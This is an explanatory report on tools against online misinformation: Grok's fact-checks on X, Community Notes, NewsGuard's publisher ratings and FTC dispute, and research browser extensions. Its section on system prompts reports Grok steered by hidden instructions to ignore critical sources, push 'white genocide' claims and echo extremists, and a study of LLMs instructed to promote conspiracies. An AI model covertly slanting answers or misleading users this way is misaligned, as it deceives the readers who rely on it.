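In Wack and Warren's data, Grok took a median of 59 seconds to reply. Only 3.3% of the posts people asked about displayed a Community Note, and the typical note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Of the posts that Grok rated false, 7.0% displayed a note. NewsGuard found nearly the same share in a much smaller sample of false posts about the midterms, which makes the 7.0% figure more believable, though some of Grok's "false" verdicts are wrong.

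Grok's reply speed matters less because users often wait hours before asking. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from its first three months on X. Users who asked Grok to verify a post did so a median of six hours after it went up. Grok's typical reply got 44 views and no likes or reposts. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) found similarly low engagement in over a million posts involving Grok, even though users often asked it to settle heated political arguments.

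A mother who asked Grok about the flu-vaccine post would get an answer within minutes, but someone who scrolled past the post would not see that answer. In practice, Grok mostly informs the person who asks rather than labeling the post for everyone, so few other people are in a position to catch its mistakes.

### How often Grok is right

Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had checked. On 13.6%, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The versions of Grok that developers pay to use did better than the public bot, and the gap between them and the fact-checkers was no longer significant. Wack and Warren cite a later version of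 the study, with 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers, in which Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

These numbers are low for everyone, and they show that many posts don't fit neatly into "true" or "false". They don't show that Grok is as reliable as a team of fact-checkers, because three professionals who disagree can compare their evidence and settle on an answer, while a reader who asks Grok gets one verdict.

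Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports from the same research that the bots also rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had marked as misleading. Some of these ratings will be the bots' errors, but others may result from the question the bots were asked. Of the displayed notes that Wack and Warren examined under posts Grok had rated true, 37% objected to the framing, missing context or a side detail rather than the main claim. Someone who asked "is this true?" about the flu post could likewise get a yes, because its 40% figure is real.

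Grok is weakest on breaking news and on images. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, drew on about 130,000 posts and found Grok's answers on wartime footage inconsistent. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reported that Grok missed some manipulated material in the 2026 war but also gave accurate answers that cited professional fact-checkers, including Factnameh, which works in Persian. Chatbots, like note writers, depend on fact-checkers' work.

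AI tools can also repeat each other's mistakes. In October 2025, Grok's replies misdated MSNBC's footage of the Boston protest to 2017 and cited "multiple fact-checks" as confirmation. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI* traced the error to an unapproved Community Note, probably the AI-written draft that also misled Senator Ted Cruz. Two days later, Grok was giving the right year.

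A reader could catch this kind of error by opening the sources, but Grok often doesn't provide them. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30% of the answers linked to or named a source, 60% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. Alex Mahadevan, who teaches media literacy, told Al Jazeera in *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* that he trains people to leave a doubtful post and look for reliable sources elsewhere, but sees the opposite happening with Grok.

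### Tests of other chatbots

Organisations that test chatbots on false claims reach very different results. In January 2026, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots, including Grok, on ten false claims from the news and reported that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave it misinformation about fake images and false stories, sometimes after it had published a correction. But when NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard tested chatbots that summer with 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda, the chatbots mostly debunked it. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots did better than ordinary search engines, and that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

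The choice of claims probably explains much of the difference, since state propaganda that fact-checkers have already covered is easier to check than a new rumour. All three testers work in journalism or fact-checking, and NewsGuard again has a commercial interest in the result. A chatbot that answered "false" to everything would also get a perfect score on a test made up only of false claims, but it would be wrong about half the time on X, where about half the questions concern true posts.

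Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a larger test, with claims of every kind. Researchers asked 15 models to pick the rating that PolitiFact had given each of more than 6,000 claims on its scale from true to false. Models that relied on their training alone scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1. Models still performed poorly with web search and extra reasoning, but they improved when the researchers supplied good evidence. Picking the exact rating is harder than telling true from false, so the scores understate how useful the models would be to an ordinary reader. The results still suggest that a chatbot's sources matter more than how capable it is, and on X the owner controls those sources.

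### What readers do with the answer

Matthew DeVerna, who led the Stanford test, also ran the best-known experiment on how readers respond to AI fact-checks. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw only the headlines, a second also saw ChatGPT's assessment of each one, and a third could click to reveal it. ChatGPT 3.5, an early model with no web search, labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false. It labelled only three of the true headlines true, called four false and was unsure about the other 13.

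Seeing these assessments didn't improve discernment, the gap between belief in true and false headlines. Among people who had to see them, the gap shrank by 4.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the assessments clearly did harm in two cases. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT had wrongly called false fell by about 13 points, and belief in false headlines that it was unsure about rose by about 9. In a further group, fact-checks written by one of the researchers raised discernment by 18 points. Those checks always opened with a correct verdict, and the researchers recruited that group a year later, so this isn't a fair comparison of human and AI fact-checks.

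Some participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's assessment of each headline. Those who opened the assessment of a false headline were about 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't, even when the assessment correctly called it false. This finding attracted the most attention, but it doesn't show that the assessment caused the belief. About half of these participants opened nearly all the assessments and the other half opened few, so the comparison is largely between two kinds of people. Some may have clicked to confirm what they already believed. Among participants randomly assigned to see every assessment, belief in the same headlines did not rise significantly.

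Newer experiments give better results. Renault and colleagues showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity, and the participants' beliefs became more accurate by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checks. When the researchers named the model, reactions to Grok split along party lines, but reactions to Perplexity did not. This distrust seems specific to Grok, since knowing that a machine was involved does not seem to weaken fact-checks in general. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) found no such weakening in three experiments with 3,978 people.

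In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 people rated how much they trusted a headline, asked a chatbot about it and rated it again. The chatbot ran on GPT 5.1 and could search the web. Trust in false headlines fell and trust in true ones rose. Trust also moved with the chatbot's answer when that answer was wrong or inconclusive, which matches the two harms in the older experiment. Readers largely follow the chatbot's verdict, so how much it helps them depends largely on its accuracy.

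### Fewer people writing notes

If people can ask Grok, they may stop writing Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that estimates how Community Notes would have fared without Grok, which joined X in March 2025. They projected forward the trend from the three months before Grok joined. Over the next three months, note requests, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection.

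Three months is a short baseline, and this one included Donald Trump's return to office, when political argument on X may have been unusually heavy. Interest could have dropped afterwards anyway. A separate study that Indicator's Mantzarlis co-wrote found signs of fatigue among contributors, whose unpaid work rarely appears in public. Renault and colleagues also found a substantial drop in proposed notes when Grok arrived, but they don't claim that Grok caused it.

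Bobek and colleagues describe the two systems as complements. Only 4.9% of the posts that users asked Grok about had a note of any kind, and posts with more questions to Grok were no more or less likely to get a visible one. But their study compares posts with one another, so it could not detect volunteers who now ask Grok instead of writing notes. Zhou and Hou's result is better evidence on whether this happens, and it makes some loss of volunteers likely.

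When users ask Grok about a post, X now also passes the post to AI note writers, which can lead to a note that everyone sees. But as volunteers leave, the notes depend more on Grok, because X's own note-writing program runs on it.

### Changing the answers by changing the instructions

A chatbot's operator can steer it with a system prompt, a text that the model receives before every conversation and that users normally don't see. A few words there can affect every answer without retraining the model. Grok's developer, xAI, which is now part of SpaceXAI, had several public failures involving Grok's system prompt in 2025.

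In February, users got Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. The xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added it without asking, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Musk had made the unfounded claim that the country's leaders were promoting one. According to AFP, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". When asked who was responsible, Grok named Musk as the "most likely" culprit, but this is not evidence because a chatbot has no record of who edited its instructions. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to review changes before they took effect, and to monitor the answers around the clock.

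The following month Musk complained that Grok relied on Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, and the magazine Rolling Stone, and said an update was coming. He also said he would use a later version of Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then train on the result. In early July xAI added instructions to Grok's published prompt to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed old instructions in a separate piece of code, which it said had run for 16 hours and made Grok echo users' extremist posts.

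Publishing the prompt was an improvement because outsiders could read the new lines about the media. But according to xAI, the text that caused the problems in July was not in that prompt. A published prompt also does not show how the company trained the model or which sources its search tool favours. Outsiders cannot check Grok the way they can check X's Community Notes, by rerunning the formula on the public data and comparing the results.

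The instructions given to an LLM have a large effect on what its users believe. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM. The researchers told the LLM to argue either for or against the theory, and it moved belief substantially in both directions. People trusted AI more after talking to the version that argued for the conspiracy. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to make that case. A platform's owner could therefore use instructions to protect readers as easily as to mislead them.

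He, Horne and Nevo tested a chatbot closer to what Musk said he wanted, restricting its searches to left-leaning or right-leaning news outlets and telling it to adopt the matching outlook. Participants still moved towards its verdicts when its slant opposed their own politics, though less so for some true headlines.

Grok's verdicts showed little sign of favouring Musk's side in 2025. Renault and colleagues found that users of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and that both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate Republicans' posts inaccurate. Professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters show the same pattern, and Perplexity has a different owner, so the result is unlikely to come from one company's instructions. Because users choose which posts to ask about, they would also see if Grok declined to answer questions about Musk's posts, whereas X could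 have its note-writing program skip them without anyone noticing. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok declined on about 2% of the posts for which they recovered an answer.

A small slant in Grok's answers would be harder to notice than the crude failures that outsiders caught, such as Grok raising South Africa in answers about other subjects. An instruction to treat one newspaper as slightly less reliable would produce answers that looked normal. Comparing Grok with Perplexity would not establish whether Grok was slanted, because the two gave different ratings on nearly half the posts they both checked.

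Readers can't change Grok's instructions or sources, but they can ask a different bot. Many already choose between Grok and Perplexity by party, with Republicans requesting most of Grok's fact-checks and Democrats most of Perplexity's. When the two bots contradict each other about a post, Republicans and Democrats may come away with different answers.

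## NewsGuard: a browser extension with publisher ratings

NewsGuard, an American company, rates news publishers for reliability and sells a browser extension that shows each publisher's score beside links in search results and social media feeds. Readers choose whether to install the extension, but NewsGuard decides how publishers are rated. When researchers had a random group of Americans install the extension in 2020, it hardly changed what they read or believed, except perhaps among the heaviest readers of unreliable sites. Since 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, has restricted how advertising agencies can use ratings like NewsGuard's.

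### How a site gets its score

The journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded NewsGuard in 2018. By February 2026 it had rated 38,742 news sources, including 12,765 websites, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Its analysts judge each site against nine criteria. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists the points for each.

| Criterion | Points |
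|---|---|
| Does not publish much false or badly misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects its errors | 12.5 |
| Keeps news and opinion apart | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses its ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Says who is in charge, and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers and says who they are | 5 |

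NewsGuard gives a site either all the points for a criterion or none. An analyst drafts a "Nutrition Label" that explains each decision with examples, and contacts the publisher for comment if the site seems likely to fail any criterion. At least one senior editor and both chief executives review the label before it appears. NewsGuard calls sites that score below 60 unreliable. The extension used to show only a red mark for those sites and a green mark for the rest, but it now shows the score. Satire sites and platforms for users' posts get a description but no score.

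The score combines accuracy with openness, which can produce odd results near the cutoff. A site that regularly published serious falsehoods, and so failed the first two criteria, would score 60 if it passed everything else. NewsGuard describes that score as "Credible with Exceptions". A second site might publish nothing false but have an anonymous owner, editor and writers, mix opinion into its news, and have printed no corrections for years because it had made no errors. It would score 57.5 and count as unreliable. The first site would probably also fail on corrections and score 47.5. These details are in the label, but a reader has to click to see it.

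The score also doesn't measure the reliability of a particular article. If a newspaper with a score of 95 misreported the flu-vaccine study, its headline would still have 95 beside it. The original flu post links to no publisher, so it would have no score.

Some of NewsGuard's criteria are easy to check, such as whether a site names its owner, but others take judgement, such as whether it publishes falsehoods "at a significant level". The two criteria that depend most on judgement carry 40 of the 100 points. NewsGuard can also revise the criteria. In 2020 the first criterion asked whether a site repeatedly published false content, and it now also covers "egregiously misleading" content. Subscribers have no setting to restore the old wording or to count accuracy but not bylines.

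The ratings may also affect publishers. NewsGuard reports that more than 2,000 websites improved their practices after its analysts contacted them. It doesn't say how many became more accurate and how many only added the owner's name to a page.

### A trial with 3,337 Americans

The main test of the extension is an experiment by Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*. In May and June 2020 they surveyed American adults through the polling company YouGov and asked everyone whether they would be willing to install a browser extension. They then gave a randomly chosen group an incentive to install NewsGuard, which was free at the time. A script confirmed that 95% of that group had it running at the start and 80% in the final week. Of the 3,337 people who completed both surveys, 968 also shared records of the websites they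 visited.

After three to four weeks, the group with the extension was reading news of about the same quality as the group without it. The researchers measured quality in five ways, including the number of visits to unreliable sites and the average NewsGuard score of the news each person read. Every difference was smaller than 0.08 standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect. Trust in the media did not change measurably either.

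The participants also judged ten widely shared statements about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, six of them false. The groups' belief in the false statements differed by less than 0.03 standard deviations, as did their belief in the true ones. The extension therefore did not improve discernment, but it also did not make people doubt true claims.

The one encouraging result was among the tenth of participants whose news had the lowest scores before the trial. With the extension, the average score of the news they read rose by 5.4%. It was up 8.6% in the two weeks after 1 July, when NewsGuard began charging and the free version stopped showing ratings. Aslett and colleagues suggest that people had gradually learned which sources to avoid.

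This result is weak evidence. It comes from about 97 people, a tenth of the 968, split between the two groups, and the researchers looked for the effect only after their planned tests had found nothing. They also tested older people, Republicans and people with few digital skills separately and found no effect in any of these groups, so one positive result could be chance.

The measure is also partly circular, because a reader's news counts as better when NewsGuard scores it higher. This matters less because NewsGuard's ratings mostly matched other people's judgements. It rated 88% of the sites on a separate list of fake-news publishers as unreliable, and 99% of those on a list of mainstream publishers as reliable.

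### Why installing it changed so little

Most participants had little room to improve. More than 65% had visited no unreliable site in the weeks before the trial, and the average score of the news they read was already 87.6. Only 1.5% had an average below 60.

Participants also rarely saw the scores while choosing what to read. A score beside a search result can only help someone who is comparing results, and the median participant spent a few seconds a day on Google's results pages. People who go straight to a familiar site have already chosen what to read. The extension worked only on desktop computers at the time, so participants saw no scores on their phones.

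Readers who did see a low score may have had their own opinion of the site. Aslett and colleagues point out that Americans' attitudes to news sources follow party lines, and a small icon may not be enough to shift them. Of those who installed the extension, 94% felt neutral or positive about it and 41% liked it, but this doesn't show that they acted on its ratings.

Fact-checkers' warnings had far larger effects in the experiments that Martel and Rand pooled, but those participants had to look at each headline, and each warning was about the claim in that headline. NewsGuard's users had to come across a score during ordinary browsing, then judge one story from its publisher's general record.

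A later study gives a reason to think that scores in search results could still matter. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports that looking up a false story to check it can make people more likely to believe it. The researchers used NewsGuard's scores to measure the quality of the results people found. They did not test whether showing people those scores would help, but someone checking a doubtful story is the kind of reader who compares sources.

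People outside an experiment have no incentive to install the extension, and it now costs money. Subscribers are probably more careful about sources than most people, and the heaviest readers of unreliable sites, who might benefit most, are the least likely to want it.

### The customers who aren't readers

NewsGuard sells subscriptions to the extension and a newsletter, and licenses its ratings to businesses. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* lists technology platforms, news aggregators, AI providers and advertising companies among the ratings' users. Readers who use those services have not chosen NewsGuard's standard and may not know that it applies.

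Advertisers want the ratings because software places most online advertisements, and an average campaign runs on about 44,000 websites, too many to check by hand. Advertising agencies offer "brand safety" services to keep clients' advertisements off embarrassing sites. NewsGuard reported that in 2019 the insurer GEICO had unintentionally become the largest advertiser on Sputnik News, a site the Kremlin controls. A low score can therefore reduce a publisher's advertising revenue even if its readers never see the score.

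Since 2022, Newsmax, a conservative cable channel and website with a low score, has accused NewsGuard of bias against conservative media. NewsGuard blames the score on Newsmax's failure to follow basic journalistic practices. It points out that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, and that the conservative Washington Examiner scores higher than the liberal Daily Beast. Consortium News, a left-leaning site, sued NewsGuard over the low rating it received, and in March 2025 a federal court dismissed the case because the ratings were protected opinion.

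This evidence doesn't settle whether the ratings are biased. NewsGuard picked the pairs of outlets, and ratings slanted towards either side could still draw complaints from both. Lower average scores for conservative sites wouldn't prove bias either, just as the number of labels didn't prove that Meta's fact-checkers were biased. A better test would be to have people with different politics apply the nine criteria to the same sites and compare their scores with NewsGuard's.

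### From an investigation to a merger condition

In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote on X that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. President Trump made him the FTC's chairman in January 2025. On 20 May the agency sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. The 31-part demand covered the company's ratings, methods, finances, customers and journalists' notes since 2018.

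The demand was one of 17 in an investigation of advertising boycotts. Ferguson sets out the theory in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, the FTC's reply to NewsGuard's objections. Ad agencies normally compete, partly by offering clients better or cheaper ways to avoid unsuitable sites. If they agree to use the same lists of unsuitable sites, a listed publisher loses advertising from all of them, and an advertiser who wants a different standard cannot switch to an agency that uses one. US antitrust law can forbid such an agreement regardless of the publishers' politics.

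The FTC was also reviewing a merger between Omnicom and the Interpublic Group (IPG), two of the largest advertising agencies in the world. In June 2025 it proposed to allow the merger on the condition that the new company not steer advertising based on publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax objected that the condition was too weak. In an article carried by the radio station WJBC, a Newsmax host complained that the order did not stop agencies from using ratings services like NewsGuard.

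The FTC's final order, in September, defined political viewpoints to include views on "the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". NewsGuard argues that this rewording, made at the request of a publisher it had rated poorly, turned a rule that did not apply to it into a blacklist. Ferguson replies that the order names no company and applies to every brand-safety service, and that the FTC acted on comments from several groups, including the British broadcaster GB News.

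TechFreedom (2025), a technology policy think tank, warned before the rewording that the condition took the FTC from its usual work of policing commercial speech into policing non-commercial speech.

### The lawsuit and the settlements

NewsGuard sued the FTC and Ferguson on 6 February 2026. It argues that its ratings are journalism protected by the First Amendment, and that officials punished it because they disliked its opinions. It also argues that the government would have no power to correct the ratings even if they were biased. NewsGuard rejects the charge of censorship because it is a private company and the First Amendment limits only the government. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Sues FTC, Claims Omnicom/IPG Condition Unconstitutional* quotes NewsGuard's claim that Ferguson had "embraced the censor's role".

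In March the FTC refused NewsGuard's separate request to cancel the demand. Ferguson, whom the lawsuit accuses, wrote the decision. He argued that the FTC had not singled NewsGuard out, that legal costs are a normal part of any investigation, and that the company had not changed what it published in the nine months since the demand arrived.

On 15 April the FTC and eight states accused three more agencies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, of colluding since 2018 through trade associations to set a common "Brand Safety Floor". The FTC announced settlements the same day, and a federal court in Texas later approved them. The agencies admitted no wrongdoing. Havas has since accepted a similar order, and the FTC says all of the industry's "Big Six" agencies are now under such orders.

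The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Dentsu US, Inc* (2026) forbids Dentsu to agree with rival agencies to limit business with a publisher over its news or political content. Other terms go beyond collusion and apply even when Dentsu acts alone. For ten years, it may not use ratings based on a third party's journalistic standards to decide where clients' advertisements go, unless a client expressly asks. It also may not offer one client's list of excluded sites to another.

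Under the exception, an advertiser can still choose NewsGuard, but an agency can no longer make it the default. Advertisers hire agencies so that they don't have to make such choices for thousands of websites. The collusion theory alone would not require this restriction, because an agency that picked NewsGuard independently, while its rivals picked other services, would offer the kind of variety that the FTC says the alleged agreement destroyed.

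Within two days of the settlements, the FTC withdrew its demand and told the court that the settlements had resolved the issues behind it. NewsGuard replied that the settlements made its position worse. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused to issue a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have blocked the FTC while the case went on. According to NewsGuard's lawyer, she found that the company had not shown irreparable harm. She left NewsGuard free to ask again, but it appealed immediately.

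The appeals court in Washington heard the case on 6 October 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on what kind of harm the company had suffered. The latest reports, from that week, mention no decision.

The watchdog Media Matters, which received a similar demand, has done better in court. In August 2025 a judge blocked the demand as probable retaliation for its reporting on X, and the appeals court voted two to one against suspending that ruling. After the April settlements, the FTC asked to drop its appeal on the grounds that the dispute was over. MediaPost's *FTC Wants To Withdraw Appeal Against Media Matters* quotes the group's reply that the agency seemed to be "strategically seeking to avoid an adverse decision". Withdrawing the demands makes a higher court less likely to rule on whether they were lawful,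 while the restrictions on the agencies stay in place.

### Reaching a tool through its customers

No FTC order applies to the extension. In January 2026 the agency narrowed its request for customers' names to exclude individuals. Readers can still install NewsGuard and see the same scores as before.

But the scores come from a database that businesses also pay for. NewsGuard says that its legal costs from the investigation came close to 30% of what it earns from brand-safety services, and that one long-standing client declined to renew, citing "recent developments". Other agencies and advertisers may stay away even if no order requires it. If that income fell far enough, the company would have to charge readers more, rate fewer sites or update its ratings less often. With less frequent updates, subscribers would see out-of-date scores and have no way to know why.

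Officials can also pressure the companies that distribute a tool. In 2020 NewsGuard's extension came free with Microsoft's Edge browser. In February 2025 Senator Ted Cruz's committee announced that Microsoft had disavowed its support for NewsGuard after he pressed the company to do so.

Customers could also exploit NewsGuard's dependence on their business. NewsGuard sells data to AI companies and platforms while publishing tests of chatbots and reports on platforms, such as its figures on false midterm claims on X. A large client might want a gentler report or a better score for a publisher it owns. There is no evidence that NewsGuard has agreed to such a request. Because it publishes its reasons for each score, an unexplained change would be easier to spot, but a decision not to investigate a client would leave no similar public record.

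Readers' subscriptions would be the hardest income for an outsider to cut off, but NewsGuard would need enough of them to fund its work. At the 2020 price of $2.99 a month, 100,000 subscribers would bring in about $3.6 million a year to keep ratings of nearly 39,000 sources up to date. Government money carries its own risk. Ferguson's 2024 post about boycotts also criticized NewsGuard for receiving money from a State Department office.

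## Extensions that change a feed without the platform's consent

NewsGuard's subscribers can remove its extension, but they can't replace the company's judgement with someone else's. Researchers have built other browser extensions that work without the platform's agreement. One shows readers the verdicts of people they have chosen, and others re-rank a social media feed before it reaches the screen. In two large experiments, re-ranking extensions made Americans feel slightly less hostile towards the other political party, but neither experiment showed that people became better informed. Platforms can obstruct such tools, and US law gives their developers little certainty.

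### Choosing whose verdict to see

Trustnet, developed at MIT, lets readers mark any web page as accurate or inaccurate and see how people they trust have marked it. It began as a news-sharing website. *Surfacing Trust, Assessment, and Provenance for Better News Sharing* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and Karger, 2022) reports a survey of 157 people, which found that they already asked friends to check stories through comments and other features that platforms count as engagement. It also describes a later trial in which 14 people used the site for a week. Because few readers will leave the networks where their friends are, the next version was an extension that works on top of other sites. *A Browser Extension for in-place Signaling and Assessment of Misinformation* (Jahanbakhsh and Karger, 2024) describes how it works and what its first users thought of it.

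A reader keeps a private list of people she trusts and a public list of people she follows. When she opens a page that any of them has assessed, a panel appears at the side. Its colour reflects her own assessment if she has made one, otherwise the assessments of the people she trusts, or those of the people she follows if nobody she trusts has assessed the page. Green means that everyone in the relevant group marked the page accurate, red that everyone marked it inaccurate, and orange that they disagree. Jahanbakhsh and Karger considered shading the panel by the proportion on each side, but the majority's colour would have hidden a single dissenter, who they thought might lead the reader out of an echo chamber.

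People often read a headline without opening the story, so the extension also checks the links on the page the reader is viewing. It puts an icon beside each link that her contacts have assessed. It fades the links they marked inaccurate, because people tend to believe a headline more if they have seen it before.

Suppose the mother who half believes the flu-vaccine post has a friend who is a nurse, and has listed him in Trustnet as someone she trusts. He marks the post inaccurate and explains that the children in the study were already in hospital. When the mother next comes across the post, she sees a red cross beside it. Strangers can't remove the cross by voting, as they can with a Community Note, because the extension shows only assessments from people she has chosen.

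The extension identifies content by its web address, but the same page can have several addresses. X shortens every link that users post, Facebook adds a tracking code to the end, and the BBC's British address redirects American visitors to a different one. The extension therefore follows each link's redirects to the final page and strips off the tracking codes. The researchers wrote exceptions for YouTube, where the part normally stripped identifies the video, and for Facebook photos, Hacker News and Google News. When the browser's security rules stop the extension from following a link, Trustnet's server follows it instead. The server also stores where links lead to speed up later lookups.

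An address identifies a page, not the claim on it, so if someone rewords the flu post or shares a screenshot of it, the copy has a new address and no red cross. Meta's old programme handled this better because its software searched for copies of anything a fact-checker had faulted.

### Thirty-two strangers

In the study, 32 people used Trustnet for two weeks and agreed to assess two items a day. They submitted 641 assessments. Some were on politics and health, and others were on subjects that professional fact-checkers seldom cover, such as sport, diets, home improvement and celebrity gossip. Many participants wanted assessments from people with direct experience of a subject, such as patients for medicine and immigrants for foreign affairs.

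*New tool empowers users to fight online misinformation*, MIT EECS's own account of the work, reports that untrained people could use the tool to assess misinformation effectively. The study of the tool only weakly supports this, because the researchers analysed participants' reasons and did not set out to measure how often their verdicts were right. The most common reasons were good, such as whether an article separated fact from opinion and cited credible sources. But good reasons can still lead to a wrong verdict, and some reasons were poor. For example, one participant rejected a study because the group behind it promoted LGBTQ rights.

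The study also didn't test trust between people who know one another, which the tool is built around. The researchers asked volunteers to refer friends but couldn't recruit any of them, so they set every participant to follow all the others. Participants' most common worry was that biased or malicious assessors would abuse the system, a reasonable concern among strangers that would matter less among chosen friends. They rated the tool's usefulness if many people adopted it at an average of 2.57 out of 5.

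Even keen users would leave most pages unassessed. Participants averaged about 1.4 assessments a day, so a reader who trusted 20 equally active people would have about 29 newly assessed pages a day. She would be unlikely to come across any of them unless those people read much the same things as she does.

Readers most likely to have the same sources as their friends are also likely to make the same mistakes. If everyone the mother trusts believes the flu post, she sees a green tick beside it, which is worse than no label. Trustnet tries to limit this problem by showing her when people outside her network have assessed a page and naming up to ten of them, starting with those trusted by the most users. MIT EECS also mentions suggesting trusted assessors, such as the US Food and Drug Administration. She can ignore either suggestion. Jahanbakhsh and Karger accept this as a consequence of letting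 her choose, because they think the alternative is a central authority that decides for everyone.

### A model that guesses the reader's own verdict

A model could learn from the assessments a person has already made and predict assessments for pages that have none. Jahanbakhsh, Katsis and colleagues (2023) built such a model for individual readers in *Exploring the Use of Personalized AI for Identifying Misinformation on Social Media* and found that readers started to follow its predictions.

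The main analysis covers 50 people, each of whom judged 78 tweets about Covid-19 as accurate or inaccurate. Two identical copies of a model learned from each person's answers to the first 26 tweets. For the next 26, one copy predicted each answer without showing its predictions. For the last 26, the second copy displayed its predictions beside the tweets. Both copies kept learning as the person answered, so they should have been about equally good at predicting that person's answers.

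People agreed with their model on 65.6% of tweets when its predictions were hidden and on 74.7% when they were visible. This gap widened the longer people worked with the model.

The model's predictions drew only on a reader's own earlier answers, so she had less reason to defer to it than to a fact-checker or a chatbot that can search the web. Participants knew this, and the researchers had asked them to teach the model by correcting it. The model's influence on their answers also compounds, because the model then trains on those answers. If the mother had accepted several posts against vaccines, her model would predict that she'd find the flu post accurate, and seeing that prediction would make her more likely to do so.

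Everyone in the experiment saw the hidden condition first, and the whole task took about an hour, so some of the extra agreement may have come from tiredness. The researchers also counted how often people agreed with the model but not how often they were right, so the results don't show whether people's judgement got worse.

Asking people for reasons might help. When participants who could see the model's predictions wrote down why they believed or doubted a tweet, they agreed with the model no more often than when its predictions were hidden. But beyond a minimum of three per feed, they chose when to give reasons, and they did so more often when they felt sure, so they might have resisted the model on those tweets anyway. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also point out that in everyday use, people would probably step in only when a prediction was obviously wrong. People would then have no occasion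 to give reasons for the predictions they accepted.

Participants were split on whether they wanted such a tool. Twenty-five liked the idea of a first filter for obvious falsehoods. Six objected that there is one truth, or that experts should give the verdicts. One of the six said of a model that catered to her feelings, "I don't necessarily want that."

### How an extension re-ranks a feed

Trustnet adds marks to a page and leaves everything where it was, but other extensions change what the page displays. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of one such extension on X. *Science* published the research in 2025.

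When a reader opens X's "For You" feed, X's servers send the browser a batch of posts chosen by its algorithm. The extension intercepts the batch before the page displays it and passes it to the researchers' server, where an LLM picks out the posts about politics, social issues and the news. The LLM scores each of these from 0 to 8, giving one point for each of eight harmful attitudes it finds, such as hostility to the other party's supporters, support for political violence and biased judgement of politicised facts. The server moves posts that score four or more down the list and sends the new order back to the browser, which displays it as though it had come from X. This adds about three seconds when the feed first opens. A reader who scrolls far enough still reaches the demoted posts.

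The flu post would probably score one point at most, so it would stay near the top. An accurate report that mocked the other party, wished violence on it and rejected any cooperation with it could drop out of sight.

An extension can only rearrange what the platform sends. Piccardi and colleagues couldn't draw on all of X's posts, so when they tested showing people more hostile posts instead of fewer, they had to borrow posts from other participants' feeds.

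### Ten days on X

The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X and ran the study in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign. The 1,256 people who finished agreed to use X only through a web browser. All feeds stayed the same for the first three days. Over the next seven, some people saw fewer hostile posts, others saw more, and control groups saw their normal feeds.

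About a tenth of the posts in the original feeds counted as hostile. The extension cut participants' exposure to them by 91% in one treatment and raised it by 23% in the other. On a scale from 0 to 100 measuring warmth towards supporters of the other party, participants who had seen fewer hostile posts scored 2.11 points higher than their control group, and those who had seen more scored 2.48 points lower.

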